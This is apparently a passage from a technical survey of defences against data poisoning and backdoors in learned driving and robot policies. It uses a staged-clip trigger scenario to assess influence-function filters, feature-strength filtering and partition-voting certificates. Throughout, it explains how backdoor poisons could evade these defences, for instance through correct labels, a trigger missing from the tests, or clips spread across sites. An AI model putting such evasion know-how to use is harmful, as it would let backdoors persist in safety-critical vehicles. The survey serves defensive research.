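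$$\text{score}(\xi)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} R_i \sum_{a'\in\tau_i}\ \sum_{a\in\xi}\Psi(a',a)$$

where $R_i$ is the value of attempt $\tau_i$, and $\Psi(a',a)$ is the influence of the demonstrated action $a$ on the likelihood of the robot's action $a'$. For example, if a demonstration has a total influence of 6 on the actions in a failed attempt and 2 on those in a successful one, its score is (−6 + 2)/2 = −2. The researchers remove the demonstrations with the lowest scores and retrain.

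They tested this on three simulated tasks with 300 demonstrations each, and on three tasks for a real arm with 120 to 160 each. One of the real tasks was tying a rope around a cleat, which the arm learned from demonstrations of mixed quality. Choosing demonstrations by influence improved the arm's success rate on this task by 38%, averaged over two experiments, one that removed demonstrations and one that selected new ones.

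In another task, the arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. The operator slid the bin in 80 demonstrations, and in 40 others first picked it up and moved it. The researchers then shifted the weight inside the bin so that sliding became unreliable. An arm trained on all the demonstrations always slid the bin and failed every time, but an arm trained on demonstrations selected by influence succeeded in 84–88% of attempts.

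Simpler quality measures did badly on this task. They scored the smooth sliding demonstrations higher than the more varied pick-and-place ones, so the arm kept sliding. Agia and colleagues report that such measures sometimes work worse than choosing demonstrations at random. They also tried selecting demonstrations by loss, but left this method out of their main comparison because it performed poorly.

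How much a company can safely remove depends on the task. In simulation, about 15% of the demonstrations were enough to learn to lift an object. On a harder task with two arms, a model trained on less than a third of the demonstrations, selected by combining influence with a quality measure, beat a published model. On a third task, removing almost any demonstration reduced success.

The bookshelf task comes fairly close to a staged poison, because every demonstration was correct and the harm came from a pattern across them. The arm had to pull a book off a shelf, horizontally if the book stood alone and vertically if another book lay on top. Of the 120 demonstrations, 60 showed a lone book against a white background, 20 a stacked book against white, and 40 a stacked book against a dark background. The arm learned to associate white with pulling horizontally. In tests against a white background,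 it often pulled a stacked book horizontally, and the upper book fell. It succeeded in 11 of 25 attempts, and in 21 of 25 after the researchers removed half the demonstrations according to their influence.

A rival method used a classifier trained to tell failed attempts from successful ones. The classifier apparently relied on the stacked book, which was visible in the failures, rather than the white background that caused them. Influence avoided this mistake because it measures how each demonstration affected the robot's actions.

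But the misleading combination appeared in half of the bookshelf demonstrations, whereas only one in 10,000 of the example fleet's clips is staged. The test attempts also had the white background, which was the equivalent of a trigger.

### Cheaper and more accurate scores

*Quality over Quantity* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the formula by dropping $H$ and scaling every gradient to the same length, so the score measures only whether a demonstration and a test example push the parameters in the same direction. The method can also use gradients from only part of the network. On a real robot arm, gradients from the layers that produce movements picked out good demonstrations about as accurately (84%) as gradients from the whole model (82%).

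Their other main change, meant to improve accuracy, is to take the largest influence value across the test examples instead of the average, because a test example of one movement helps little in judging a demonstration of another. They then average the scores within each demonstration and keep or remove the whole demonstration. In a simulated task with 100 successful and 100 failed demonstrations, 99.4% of the data they kept came from successes, compared with 67.8% for the best rival method. For a real arm grasping a banana, the figures were 83.6% and 67.3%.

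*ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed to estimate influence for vision-language-action models with a billion or more parameters. It compresses the gradients layer by layer and keeps only the main directions in which they vary. For 2,500 demonstrations of 50 simulated tasks, this cut the computation from about 8,055 to 26 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor). A model trained on the best-scoring half of the demonstrations succeeded 30.3% of the time, compared with 29.4% for a model trained on all of them.

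On six real tasks, training on the best-scoring two-thirds of the demonstrations gave a success rate of 68%, compared with 60% for the full set. Choosing two-thirds by expert quality ratings gave 47%, and choosing them at random gave 50%. Each method had 150 attempts, so expert ratings and random choice differed by only four attempts, which is weak evidence that the ratings are worse than chance.

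At ATHENA's speed, a large company could afford to score the example fleet's clips. If each clip had 200 time steps, the clips would contain about 360 times as many steps as the simulated dataset. At the same speed per step, scoring them all would take roughly 9,000 GPU-hours.

However, the shortcut could miss poisons because it ignores everything outside the main directions, and 100 poisoned clips in a million add little to the overall variation. If the marking affects the gradients mainly in a minor direction, the scores would not reflect it. Xu and colleagues designed ATHENA to improve ordinary performance, for which minor directions probably matter less.

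### Tests with and without the trigger

An influence score reflects a clip's effect only on the behavior being tested. If the test set contains no marked van, it measures only ordinary driving, including braking for blocked roads. The staged clips show this same braking, so they would look neutral or useful. A company that used influence to find its most valuable clips might even give the staged clips extra weight.

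Adding a scene with the marked van parked at the kerb solves the problem only if that scene has enough weight in a clip's overall influence score. Suppose a staged clip has an influence of 0.9 on that scene and none on 999 others. Its average influence is 0.0009, which a defender could easily overlook, but its maximum is 0.9. The maximum is therefore better suited than an average to finding poisons, although Lee and colleagues introduced it for a different reason.

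Their way of combining successes and failures is less well suited to finding poisons. In one experiment, they had 5 successful and 15 failed attempts at opening a cabinet. They scored each demonstration against both groups, weighted the scores by the size of each group, and subtracted the failure score from the success score. If only one test in 1,000 failed, this weighting would make the failure almost irrelevant, so a defender should keep the two scores separate.

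### Tracing an incident back to its clips

An incident can supply the missing test. Suppose a fleet car brakes sharply on a fast road beside a parked van with the marking. The company can run the model on the recording, use the strength of braking as the test result, and compute every training clip's influence on it. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents influence functions as a way to trace a deployed robot's failures to particular demonstrations. Failures alone can be enough, since in the bin task the arm had never succeeded when the researchers computed its scores.

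The highest-scoring clips would probably include genuine clips of hard braking as well as staged ones, because both make the model more likely to brake. To separate them, the defender could cover the marking in the recording, run the model again, and use the difference in braking between the two runs as the test result. Clips that teach the model to brake in general affect both runs, so their influence largely cancels out. In the two-parameter example, the difference depends only on the second parameter, and the lorry clip scores zero. If covering the marking hardly changes the braking, the trigger is probably something else, such as the van's position.

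Tracing can't show that anyone staged the clips, because recordings of a real depot would score just as high. But it gives investigators places, dates and a vehicle to check, and examples they can use to search for similar clips.

Before any incident, a defender could compute influence for many test scenes and look for predictions that depend heavily on a few clips. This search fails if none of the scenes contains the trigger. Genuine rare events would also cause false alarms, since the model's response to a loose horse, for example, may depend on only a few clips.

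### Searching for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues use the training examples as tests, so they don't need a separate trigger test. Each poison should help the model fit the other poisons, so their filter looks for a group of examples that strongly influence one another.

They define a feature's strength by asking what one more example adds. Let $g(k)$ be the model's average margin on examples with the feature when the training data contains $k$ other such examples. The margin is the model's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. The strength is then

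$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k)$$

The method assumes that the trigger is stronger than any natural feature with the same number of examples. To estimate strength, the researchers trained 100,000 models for each experiment, usually on random halves of CIFAR-10. They used the results to estimate how much including each training example changes the margin on every other example, and put these estimates in a table with one row and one column per example.

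The filter then searches for a group whose members have the largest total influence on one another, after subtracting the total expected for a random group. There are too many possible groups to check them all, so the program starts with a random group and swaps examples in and out until no swap improves the total. It does this 1,000 times for each of ten group sizes, from 10 to 5,120. Examples that appear in many of the final groups get the highest scores, with smaller groups counting for more. The defender removes the top-scoring 10% and retrains the model.

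The researchers tested eight attacks, four of them with correct labels. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded between 16% and 99% of the time. After filtering, the rate was below 4% in every case, and accuracy on clean pictures was 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points lower. In two of the attacks, the researchers pasted a pattern onto pictures without changing anything else and kept the correct labels. These are the most relevant to staging, and the new filter did best on both:

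| Filter | Attack success, 5% of pictures poisoned | Attack success, 10% of pictures poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 51% |
| Activation clustering | 24% | 45% |
| SPECTRE | 18% | 44% |
| Spectral signatures | 9% | 25% |
| Strongest feature | 4% | 3% |

The assumption initially failed for one of the eight attacks, which used wrong labels. Poisons made up 5% of the data, and even a random half of the dataset contained so many that adding one more made no difference. The trigger's measured strength was therefore close to zero, and ranking examples by it put a random poison above a random clean picture only 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers trained the models on 30% of the data instead of half, the figure rose to 99%. Near-identical staged clips could cause the same problem at a much lower poisoning rate, because the model may need only a few of them to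 learn the scene.

A staged trigger could also escape the filter because it adds little to what the model learns from genuine clips. Khaddaj and colleagues justify their assumption by arguing that, without the poisons, a model should do badly on inputs that contain the trigger. This is reasonable for a stop sign with a sticker and the label "speed limit". In the example fleet, however, the model already learns to brake for the staged van from the 50 genuine clips of blocked roads. Suppose the margin for braking in a staged clip is 3.0 when the training data has no other staged clips and 3.2 when it has the other 99. Each clip then adds only about 0.002 on average. The model may still have learned to brake for the marking alone, but the filter could miss this because it measures strength on the training clips, where the van always blocks the road.

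Genuine rare events could easily look stronger than staged ones. Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of a rare dog breed, where accuracy improves quickly with each new picture. Clips of loads falling off lorries might work the same way. If the margin on one such clip rises from −1 to 2 when the other 49 are added to the training data, each added clip contributes about 0.06, thirty times as much as a staged clip. The filter would then flag the falling loads before the staged clips.

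The computation required is another obstacle. Each model in the CIFAR-10 tests took about 40 seconds to train, and each experiment took roughly a day on 16 graphics processors. No company could train a full driving model 100,000 times. A company could instead fill the table with influence estimates from a single model, but a million clips would need a trillion entries, and the method's theoretical guarantee holds only if the entries are accurate enough.

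### How reliable the estimates are

The influence formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, and that the loss curves upwards from there in every direction. Large networks generally don't meet these conditions, so researchers rely on approximations, and the results depend on which one they choose. Agia and colleagues first tried an obvious one for their type of model, but the demonstrations it ranked as most influential rarely resembled the robot actions they were supposed to explain. They then replaced the loss in the formula with a different quantity, which earlier studies had found to predict the effect of removing data more accurately.

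Scores also vary with the number of test attempts. In simulation, the *CUPID* rankings settled after 25 to 50 attempts on two tasks and after 50 to 100 on the most complex one. A single incident may therefore give a noisy ranking, although the defender can reduce the noise by driving past the van again on a test track.

Lee and colleagues found that averaging over all the test examples made scores unstable, and that taking the maximum instead helped. Even so, their rankings changed somewhat across three random seeds, with an agreement of 0.77 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). That may be good enough for choosing the better half of 80 demonstrations, but finding 100 staged clips in a million requires much more precision, because an error of one percentile moves a clip by 10,000 places.

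Near-identical clips cause another error. An influence score estimates the effect of removing one clip while the others stay. With 99 similar clips still in the data, removing one staged clip changes almost nothing, so adding up the scores of all 100 may greatly understate the effect of removing the whole group. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores interactions between demonstrations. The staged clips might still rank above other clips, but a defender who relies on the summed scores could wrongly conclude that the group is harmless.

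Some evidence suggests that influence scores are useful beyond the model that produced them. Xu and colleagues scored demonstrations with one vision-language-action model and used the scores to filter training data for a newer version. The newer model's average success rate was 52.5% when they removed the lowest-scoring 10% of demonstrations, compared with 41.3% when they kept them all. A backdoor may vary more from one training run to the next, because separately trained models may learn different rules from the staged clips. Averaging scores over several models would make the estimates steadier. Agia and colleagues expect this to improve accuracy, but they used a single model to save computation.

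## Training on separate partitions to limit what poisons can change

Every filter so far must find the poisons before removing them. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) leaves the poisons in the data and limits how many models each one can affect. It splits the data into separate partitions, trains a model on each, and has the models vote on each prediction. A certificate gives the number of poisons that the vote withstands.

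### The procedure and its certificate

Suppose the example fleet uses 250 partitions. The steps are:

1. Compute a number from each clip's own contents, such as the sum of its pixel values. Divide it by 250 and let the remainder decide the partition. Each partition gets about 4,000 clips.
2. Train one model on each partition, without access to the others.
3. Show a new scene to all 250 models and count the votes for each action.
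4. Take the action with the most votes. In a tie, take whichever action comes first in a fixed list.

A clip's partition must depend only on that clip. If the company assigned clips to partitions in order of arrival, one extra clip at the start would shift all the later ones and could change all 250 models. Training must also be repeatable, so that the same partition always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples in each partition and fix the random seed.

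The certificate comes from counting votes. An added clip lands in one partition, so it can change only one model and one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winning action to its closest rival, which narrows the gap by two. Suppose 180 models vote to pass a parked van, 50 vote to brake, and the other 20 vote to change lanes. The gap is 130, so 65 added clips can at worst produce a tie at 115 votes each. If "pass" comes before "brake" in the list, it wins the tie and the certificate is 65 clips. If "brake" comes first, the certificate is 64. In general, the certificate is

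$$\bar\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\left(n_{c'}+\mathbb{1}[c'<c]\right)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of votes for the winning action $c$, and $n_{c'}$ is the number for another action $c'$. The term $\mathbb{1}[c'<c]$ is 1 if $c'$ comes before $c$ in the list and 0 otherwise, and the outer brackets mean rounding down.

Removing a clip also changes at most one model. Altering a clip can change two, because the new version may land in a different partition from the old one. With the favourable tie rule, the vote of 180 to 50 therefore withstands 65 staged clips but only 32 altered ones.

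The proof assumes that every poison lands in a different partition and fully controls the model trained on that partition. The certificate therefore holds whatever the poisoned clips show, whether they are staged, edited or made by an attack nobody has invented yet, even if the attacker knows the whole procedure.

A company can compute the certificate from a poisoned dataset. If the models' votes have a certificate of 65, removing any 65 clips would leave the prediction unchanged. So if the dataset contains at most 65 poisons, they made no difference to that prediction. A certified prediction can still be wrong, for example if the models brake for a parked van because of an association in the genuine data.

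### A hundred staged clips and fifty animals

The partition rule assigns clips to partitions more or less at random, so $n$ clips reach an average of $250\,(1-(249/250)^n)$ of the 250 models. The 50 clips of animals on the motorway reach about 45 models and the 100 staged clips reach about 83, both fewer than the 126 needed for a majority.

Suppose every model trained on a staged clip learns to brake for the marking, and no other model does. The vote on the parked van is then 167 to 83 in favour of passing, and the attack fails. But voting also suppresses correct behaviour that only a minority of models learn. If only the models trained on clips with animals brake for a horse, the vote is 205 to 45 in favour of driving on.

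Real models would probably do better with the horse, since a model trained without animals may still brake for any large obstacle. The count matters more for events that need a specific response. About 175 clips of such an event are needed before a majority of the 250 models have trained on at least one.

Using fewer partitions doesn't solve the problem, because under random assignment the larger group of clips tends to reach more models however many partitions there are. With 72, for example, the animal clips reach about half the models and the staged clips reach about three-quarters.

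The certificate has the same drawback because it covers removals as well as additions. A decision that depends on the 50 animal clips can't be certified against 50 changes.

The certificate can also understate how many poisoned clips the vote withstands. In the example of the parked van, the vote withstands all 100 staged clips, but a result of 167 to 83 is certified against only about 42. To prove that 100 clips can't change the result, the company would need a gap of about 200 votes, such as 225 to 25.

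### Assigning clips by recording site

The company can do better by assigning clips to partitions by where its vehicles recorded them. It could treat each square of a map grid as a site and compute the partition from the square's coordinates. All clips from one site then go to the same partition, so the 100 staged clips reach only one model.

The same proof now applies to the number of corrupted sites. An attacker who adds, removes or alters any number of clips at one site changes only one model. A vote of 180 to 50 therefore withstands 65 corrupted sites, even if each contains thousands of poisons.

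Assigning data by site also works with far fewer partitions, so each model has more data. The table assumes that the 50 animal clips come from 50 different sites.

| Partitions | Assignment | Models that see an animal | Models that see the marked van | Largest possible certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | At random | 45 | 83 | 125 clips |
| 250 | By site | 45 | 1 | 125 sites |
| 25 | At random | 22 | 25 | 12 clips |
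| 25 | By site | 22 | 1 | 12 sites |

When clips are assigned to 25 partitions by site, 22 of the models train on animal clips and only one trains on the staged clips of the marked van, because the animal clips come from many sites and the staged clips all come from one. A single clip may not be enough for a model to learn from, but those 22 models have two or three animal clips each on average.

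Voting suppresses lessons from real local hazards as well as from staged scenes. If a real depot has a blind exit, all 100 clips of its vans come from one site, so only one model learns from them and the other 24 outvote it. The fleet can still learn to brake for vehicles across the road from clips recorded elsewhere, but it loses anything specific to the depot.

An attacker can respond by using more sites. If the attacker has 100 clips, staging ten at each of ten sites reaches at most ten of the 25 models, while staging one at each of 100 sites reaches nearly all of them. Even if all 25 models would otherwise vote to pass the parked van, poisoned clips from 13 sites in different partitions could reverse the result. The attacker would have to take the van to all 13 sites and, with 100 clips in total, could stage only seven or eight at each to change a model trained on about 40,000 clips.

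An attacker who knows the partition rule can choose sites that fall into different partitions. The company can make this harder by including a secret number in the calculation. Similarly, in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) partition images by a randomly weighted sum of pixel values, which is harder to manipulate than a plain sum. The certificate holds even without such precautions, because it assumes that the attacker's sites all fall into different partitions.

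Grouping the data in other ways limits other kinds of attackers. For example, a robot company could assign demonstrations by workstation or operator. Wang and Feizi also mention Temporal Aggregation, which trains the models on data from different periods and protects against attackers who start too late or stop too soon.

### Accuracy with less data per model

The main drawback of partitioning is that each model learns from only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits, the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. The last column of the table shows how many training images can be added or removed with the vote still provably correct for half of the test images.

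| Dataset | Partitions | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certificate for half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (60,000 images) | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| Traffic signs (39,209) | 50 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 36% | 56% | 4 |

The largest possible certificate is half the number of partitions, so adding partitions raises it. But each model then trains on less data and is weaker, which narrows the gap between votes. On traffic signs, doubling the partitions to 100 cut the certificate from 20 images to 4. The dataset has about 900 images of each kind of sign, so each of the 100 models learned from only about nine of each kind.

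Wang and Feizi ran a larger test on a version of ImageNet with images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The dataset has 1,000 classes and 1.28 million training images, slightly more than the number of clips in the example fleet. A single model was right 52.5% of the time. Accuracy fell to 35.9% with three partitions and to 18.3% with 16.

The tests used narrower networks when there were more partitions, to save computation, but the narrower width explains little of the drop in performance. A single network as narrow as those in the four-partition test reached 50.7% when trained on all the data, whereas the four networks voting together reached 32.1%.

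Partitioning reduces accuracy less on easier tasks. When a prediction counted as correct if the right class was among the top 100 guesses, accuracy fell only from 97.0% to 83.2% with 16 partitions. Choosing between braking and passing may be closer to this easier task than to picking the one correct class out of 1,000.

Wang and Feizi suggest estimating how many partitions a dataset can support by dividing its size by the number of examples a model needs to reach the desired accuracy. A company can estimate how many examples are needed by training a single model on a small part of its data, which takes little compute. Since a certificate can't exceed half the number of partitions, it can't exceed half this ratio if the company wants to preserve accuracy.

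The Lethal Dose Conjecture is an unproven claim about the limits of all defences against poisoning. If it holds, voting over partitions is close to the best possible defence when the models learn from as few examples as any learning method could.

The same reasoning implies weak guarantees for rare events. Suppose a model needs ten animal clips to learn to brake for animals. In the example fleet, one clip in 20,000 shows an animal, so a random partition must contain about 200,000 clips to include ten. The fleet then has enough clips for five partitions, which give a certificate of at most two clips. If the conjecture is right, no other defence could guarantee much more against arbitrary clips. Assigning clips by site doesn't raise the limit above two, but the limit then counts sites instead of clips, which is far more useful against an attacker who has only one site.

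### Attacks larger than the certificate

A certificate gives a minimum for the attack size the vote can withstand, so the vote can also withstand larger attacks. Wang and Feizi pasted a black square onto randomly selected training images and changed their labels to one chosen class. They then measured how often the square made the models predict that class.

| Poisons | Poisoning rate | Attack success, single model | Attack success, vote of 16 models |
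|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.0025% | 70% | 23% |
| 64 | 0.005% | 85% | 57% |
| 128 | 0.01% | 95% | 84% |
| 384 | 0.03% | 98% | 97% |

A vote among 16 models cannot be certified against more than 8 poisons. It still greatly weakened an attack with 32, but gave almost no protection against 384.

The vote did much better against a trigger of a single black pixel. The attack succeeded 67% of the time against a single model with 1,281 poisons, but only 0.4% of the time against the vote. Wang and Feizi attribute this to what they call poisoning overfitting. Each of the 16 models has only a sixteenth of the poisons, though the poisoning rate is the same. With so few poisons, a model may memorise them without learning a general response to the trigger.

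None of the driving and robot studies tested a poisoning rate as low as the example fleet's. The test with 128 poisons used the same rate as the fleet's in a dataset of similar size, and a single model learned the backdoor almost perfectly. A low rate is therefore poor protection against poisons with wrong labels and an obvious trigger. Staged clips make a weaker attack because their labels are correct. They may be more like the single black pixel, which had almost no effect on a single model with 384 poisons.

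### Overlapping training sets

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) gets somewhat larger certificates by training several models on each example. In the example fleet, the company could split its clips into 1,000 partitions and train 1,000 models, each on four partitions. Each model would still have about 4,000 clips, and each clip would reach four models in 1,000, the same share as one model in 250.

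The certificate improves because it can account for how those four models vote. The original method has to assume that every poison lands where it does the most damage, in a partition whose model votes for the winning action. With overlapping sets, a clip's four models will often disagree. If three vote to pass the van and one already votes to brake, a poison can narrow the gap by at most six votes, compared with eight if all four had voted to pass. The company adds up these reductions, largest first, to find how many poisons the vote withstands.

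This certificate is never smaller than the original one for the same share of votes. In tests, the share of images with a certificate of a given size rose by at most 3.1 percentage points on digits, 3.9 on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on traffic signs, with no loss of accuracy. But the company in the example would have to train and run four times as many models, which is a lot of extra computation for a gain of a few points.

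### Sequences of decisions

A car or robot makes many decisions in a row, and each one changes the situation it faces next. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) extends partitioning to offline reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from recorded sequences of actions and rewards. It assigns each complete recording to one partition, trains a model on each partition, and has the models vote on the next action.

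The tests used two Atari games and a simple driving simulator. In Freeway, the player crosses a road through traffic. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to hit a ball. The table gives the average reward over 20 runs for one of the learning algorithms.

| Environment | One model | 50 models voting at each moment | 50 models, with votes added up over four moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12.0 | 11.0 | 11.7 |
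| Breakout | 97.6 | 60.3 | 15.0 |
| Highway (driving) | 28.9 | 29.1 | 13.4 |

Adding up votes over several moments makes the certificate larger in Freeway, where the best action rarely changes. It works badly in Highway, where the model has to react quickly to other vehicles. Voting separately at each moment did not reduce rewards in Highway. In Breakout, rewards varied so much between runs that the size of the loss is uncertain.

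The certificates were small compared with the datasets. The largest certificate for a single action covered about 0.02% of the 121,892 recordings for Freeway and 0.01% of the 209,049 for Breakout. These shares are similar to the example fleet's poisoning rate, but many actions had much smaller certificates. Poisons can most easily change actions chosen by a narrow vote, and in Breakout, one wrong movement as the ball reaches the paddle can lose the round.

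Wu and colleagues therefore also calculated the lowest total reward an attacker could cause. Their program finds every action that a given number of poisons could make the models choose, follows each one to the next situation, and repeats the search there. The number of sequences grows so quickly that they stopped after 400 steps in Freeway and 75 in Breakout. The method also requires an environment in which the same action always has the same result, so it can't be used for real traffic.

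*Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) avoids both limits by adding random noise to each training update instead of partitioning the data. The method uses techniques from differential privacy to ensure that the finished model depends little on any single recording. It trains 50 models this way and derives certificates from the limit on each recording's effect. These guarantees hold with a stated probability, whereas those from partitions are certain.

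At similar rewards, the noise gave much larger certificates in Freeway but only slightly larger ones in Breakout:

| Game | Reward without noise | COPA: reward | COPA: average certificate | Noise: reward | Noise: average certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 20.1 | 16.4 | 10.1 recordings | 16.6 | 58.7 recordings |
| Breakout | 385.4 | 325.7 | 6.6 recordings | 320.8 | 7.6 recordings |

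More noise gave larger certificates and lower rewards. In Breakout, raising the average certificate to 16.9 recordings reduced the reward to 268.4.

Liu and colleagues also report that their method guarantees at least half the usual reward in Freeway with up to 7.17% of recordings poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. This comparison exaggerates the improvement because the percentages refer to datasets of different sizes. Their dataset had only 976 recordings, so 7.17% is about 70. The COPA figure must refer to the original dataset of 121,892, because 0.008% of 976 is less than one recording. COPA's guarantee therefore covers about ten poisoned recordings, which makes the improvement roughly sevenfold.

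A guarantee about average reward is also a weak defence against a backdoor, because the tests that measure reward use an ordinary environment where the trigger may never appear. A car could keep nearly all of its certified reward and still brake hard whenever it passes the marked van. Certificates for single actions are more useful, because a company can compute them for the scene with the van.

Highway is the closest of these tests to real driving, but it is far simpler. Its model receives the positions and speeds of the surrounding vehicles directly and chooses from a fixed set of actions. None of these studies certifies a vision-language-action model or a model that drives from camera images.

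### Steering angles and joint movements

Voting requires models to give exactly the same answer, which they rarely do when the output is a steering angle or a joint movement. If 250 models all steer slightly left by different amounts, every answer gets one vote. Averaging the outputs avoids this problem but gives no protection, because one corrupted model with an extreme output can move the average by any amount.

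A median is safer. Suppose nine models, each trained on its own partition, propose how hard to brake for a parked van. In metres per second squared, their answers in order are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 2 and 6. The median is the fifth value, 0.2. If an attacker controls any two of the models, the median can move by at most two places in either direction, so it stays between the original third and seventh values, 0.1 and 0.4. In general, with an odd number $k$ of models and $r$ poisons, the median stays between

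$$y_{(m-r)}\quad\text{and}\quad y_{(m+r)},\qquad m=\frac{k+1}{2}$$

where $y_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest answer and $r$ is less than $m$. The certificate is therefore a range, and the company has to decide whether every value in that range is safe. With four poisons, the range in the example extends from 0 to 6, which includes an emergency stop.

The range can be wide even when every model gives a sensible answer. If five models steer one metre to the right around a box and four steer one metre to the left, the median is on the right, but a single poison can move it to the left.

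Taking the median of each number separately can also cause problems when a model outputs several numbers, such as positions for a robot arm's seven joints or a driving path of fifteen points. The medians can form a combination that no model proposed, such as the elbow position from one way of reaching round an obstacle and the wrist position from another. Each number would stay within its certified range, but the arm might still hit the obstacle.

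A company could instead have the models vote on a manoeuvre, such as "brake", "pass on the left" or "pass on the right", and have a separate program calculate the exact path. The certificate would cover the choice of manoeuvre, and the program would need its own safety checks. For a robot arm, the models might vote on whether to grasp, wait or withdraw.

### Training and running many models

Training 250 models can take less than 250 times as much computation as training one, because each model is trained on only a 250th of the data. Levine and Feizi needed about 2.6 minutes for each of 50 traffic-sign models and 1.6 minutes for each of 100, so doubling the number of models raised the total training time by about a fifth. With their narrower networks, Wang and Feizi reduced the total training time from 5.3 hours for one model to 2.9 hours for 16.

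Running the models is harder, since every one of them has to process every scene. Wang and Feizi needed 15 seconds to make predictions for 50,000 images with one model and up to two minutes with 16. A vehicle would have to run all its models many times a second. It would also need enough memory to hold them. At two bytes per parameter, a vision-language-action model with a billion parameters takes up 2 gigabytes, so 250 of them take up 500 gigabytes.

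The models could share most of their parameters. To defend against attackers who change only labels, Levine and Feizi tested a version of their method that trains one image encoder on all the images without their labels, then trains a simple classifier for each partition. On traffic signs, its accuracy with 50 partitions was 97.1%, compared with 89.2% for the general method. With 400 partitions, its accuracy was still 95.8%.

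That version doesn't protect against staged clips, which would enter the shared encoder's training data and could affect every model. But a company could train the encoder on data that outsiders can't reach, such as simulations or recordings from a private test track. It would then use the field data only to train a small final part for each partition, and the certificate would cover the field data as before. If each final part had 1% of the original model's parameters, 250 of them would add two and a half times as many parameters as the original model has.

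The company could also save computation in the vehicle by having the 250 models vote on labels for a set of trusted recordings, then training a single new model on those labels alone. If a given number of poisons can't change any of the labels, it can't change the new model either. The new model's certificate is therefore only as large as the smallest certificate among the labels, so a single close vote could reduce it to almost nothing.

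## What filtering costs in coverage of real edge cases

A filter deletes any genuine rare clips it mistakes for poisons, and its recall and false-positive rate don't show how many of these clips a company loses. Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data can also override what a few of them learned from rare clips, but it leaves the clips in the dataset.

Suppose a filter for the example fleet has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 90 of the 100 staged clips and 9,999 of the 999,900 clean ones, so only 0.9% of the flagged clips are staged. For a recall $r$, a false-positive rate $f$ and a poisoning rate $\pi$, the share of flagged clips that are poisons is

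$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

For half of the flagged clips to be staged, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or 90 clean clips flagged in the whole dataset.

It also matters which clean clips the filter flags. The table compares two filters that both have a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. One flags common and rare clean clips at the same rate. The other gives genuine rare clips the same scores as staged ones, so a threshold that flags 90% of the staged clips also flags 90% of the rare ones.

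| | Flags clean clips evenly | Scores rare clips like staged ones |
|---|---|---|
| Staged clips removed | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Genuine rare clips removed | 100 of 10,000 | 9,000 of 10,000 |
| Ordinary clips removed | 9,899 of 989,900 | 999 of 989,900 |
| Clips left of each rare event, on average | 49.5 | 5 |

The second filter removes about 1% of the dataset and 90% of its edge cases. A real filter would probably fall between the first and the second, but the usual figures aren't enough to tell where.

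### Losses on data without poisons

Most companies that run a filter will presumably have no staged clips, so everything it removes is a loss. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss for a filter that cleans captioned image datasets. The filter uses pretrained encoders to compare each example with its neighbours. It checks, for instance, whether similar images have similar captions and whether a phrase recurs unusually often. It computes six such features, ranks the examples in several ways, and removes those near the top of several rankings.

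Across 19 attack set-ups, the filter caught 98.4% of the poisons on average and removed 5.4% of the clean examples. The researchers then ran it on clean data only. They counted an example as extreme on a feature if it ranked in the top 10%.

| Clean dataset | Removed overall | Removed among examples extreme on three or more features |
|---|---|---|
| CC3M (captioned web images) | 5% | 43% |
| COCO, training part (captioned photographs) | 10% | 12% |
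| COCO, validation part | 5% | 3% |
| Equal mix of these three and a fourth set, CIRR | 20% | 35% |

In CC3M, filtering disproportionately removed the most unusual examples. This pattern was weak in COCO's training set and reversed in its validation set, so a filter that looks for unusual data doesn't always remove the most unusual examples. None of this is driving data, so a company would have to measure the pattern on its own clips.

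Mixing the sources raised the losses unevenly. In the mixed set, the filter removed 41% of the CC3M examples and 26% of the CIRR examples, but only 6–7% of those from COCO. This may be because data from one source looks odd beside data from another. The same could happen when a fleet adds recordings from a new country or from cars with a new camera.

Part of the problem is that the program always removes some data. If no cut-off clearly separates a suspicious group, it removes the smallest fraction it has tried. Against one attack, it removed 10% of the data and caught no poisons at each of four poisoning rates below 5%. The example fleet's poisoning rate is far lower still, and removing 10% of its data would discard 100,000 clips.

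Filtering can remove less clean data when the data is more uniform. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026) tested a clustering filter on recordings of spoken commands. The filter never removed more than 8% of the clean recordings, and in most cases it caught over 98% of the poisons. When the defender could assume that the attacker had targeted only one command, the filter usually removed less than 0.5% of the clean recordings. A driving company might similarly search only its braking clips, but those include many of its edge cases. *SAGE* (2026) reports that several earlier filters tend to discard large volumes of clean data to catch the poisons.

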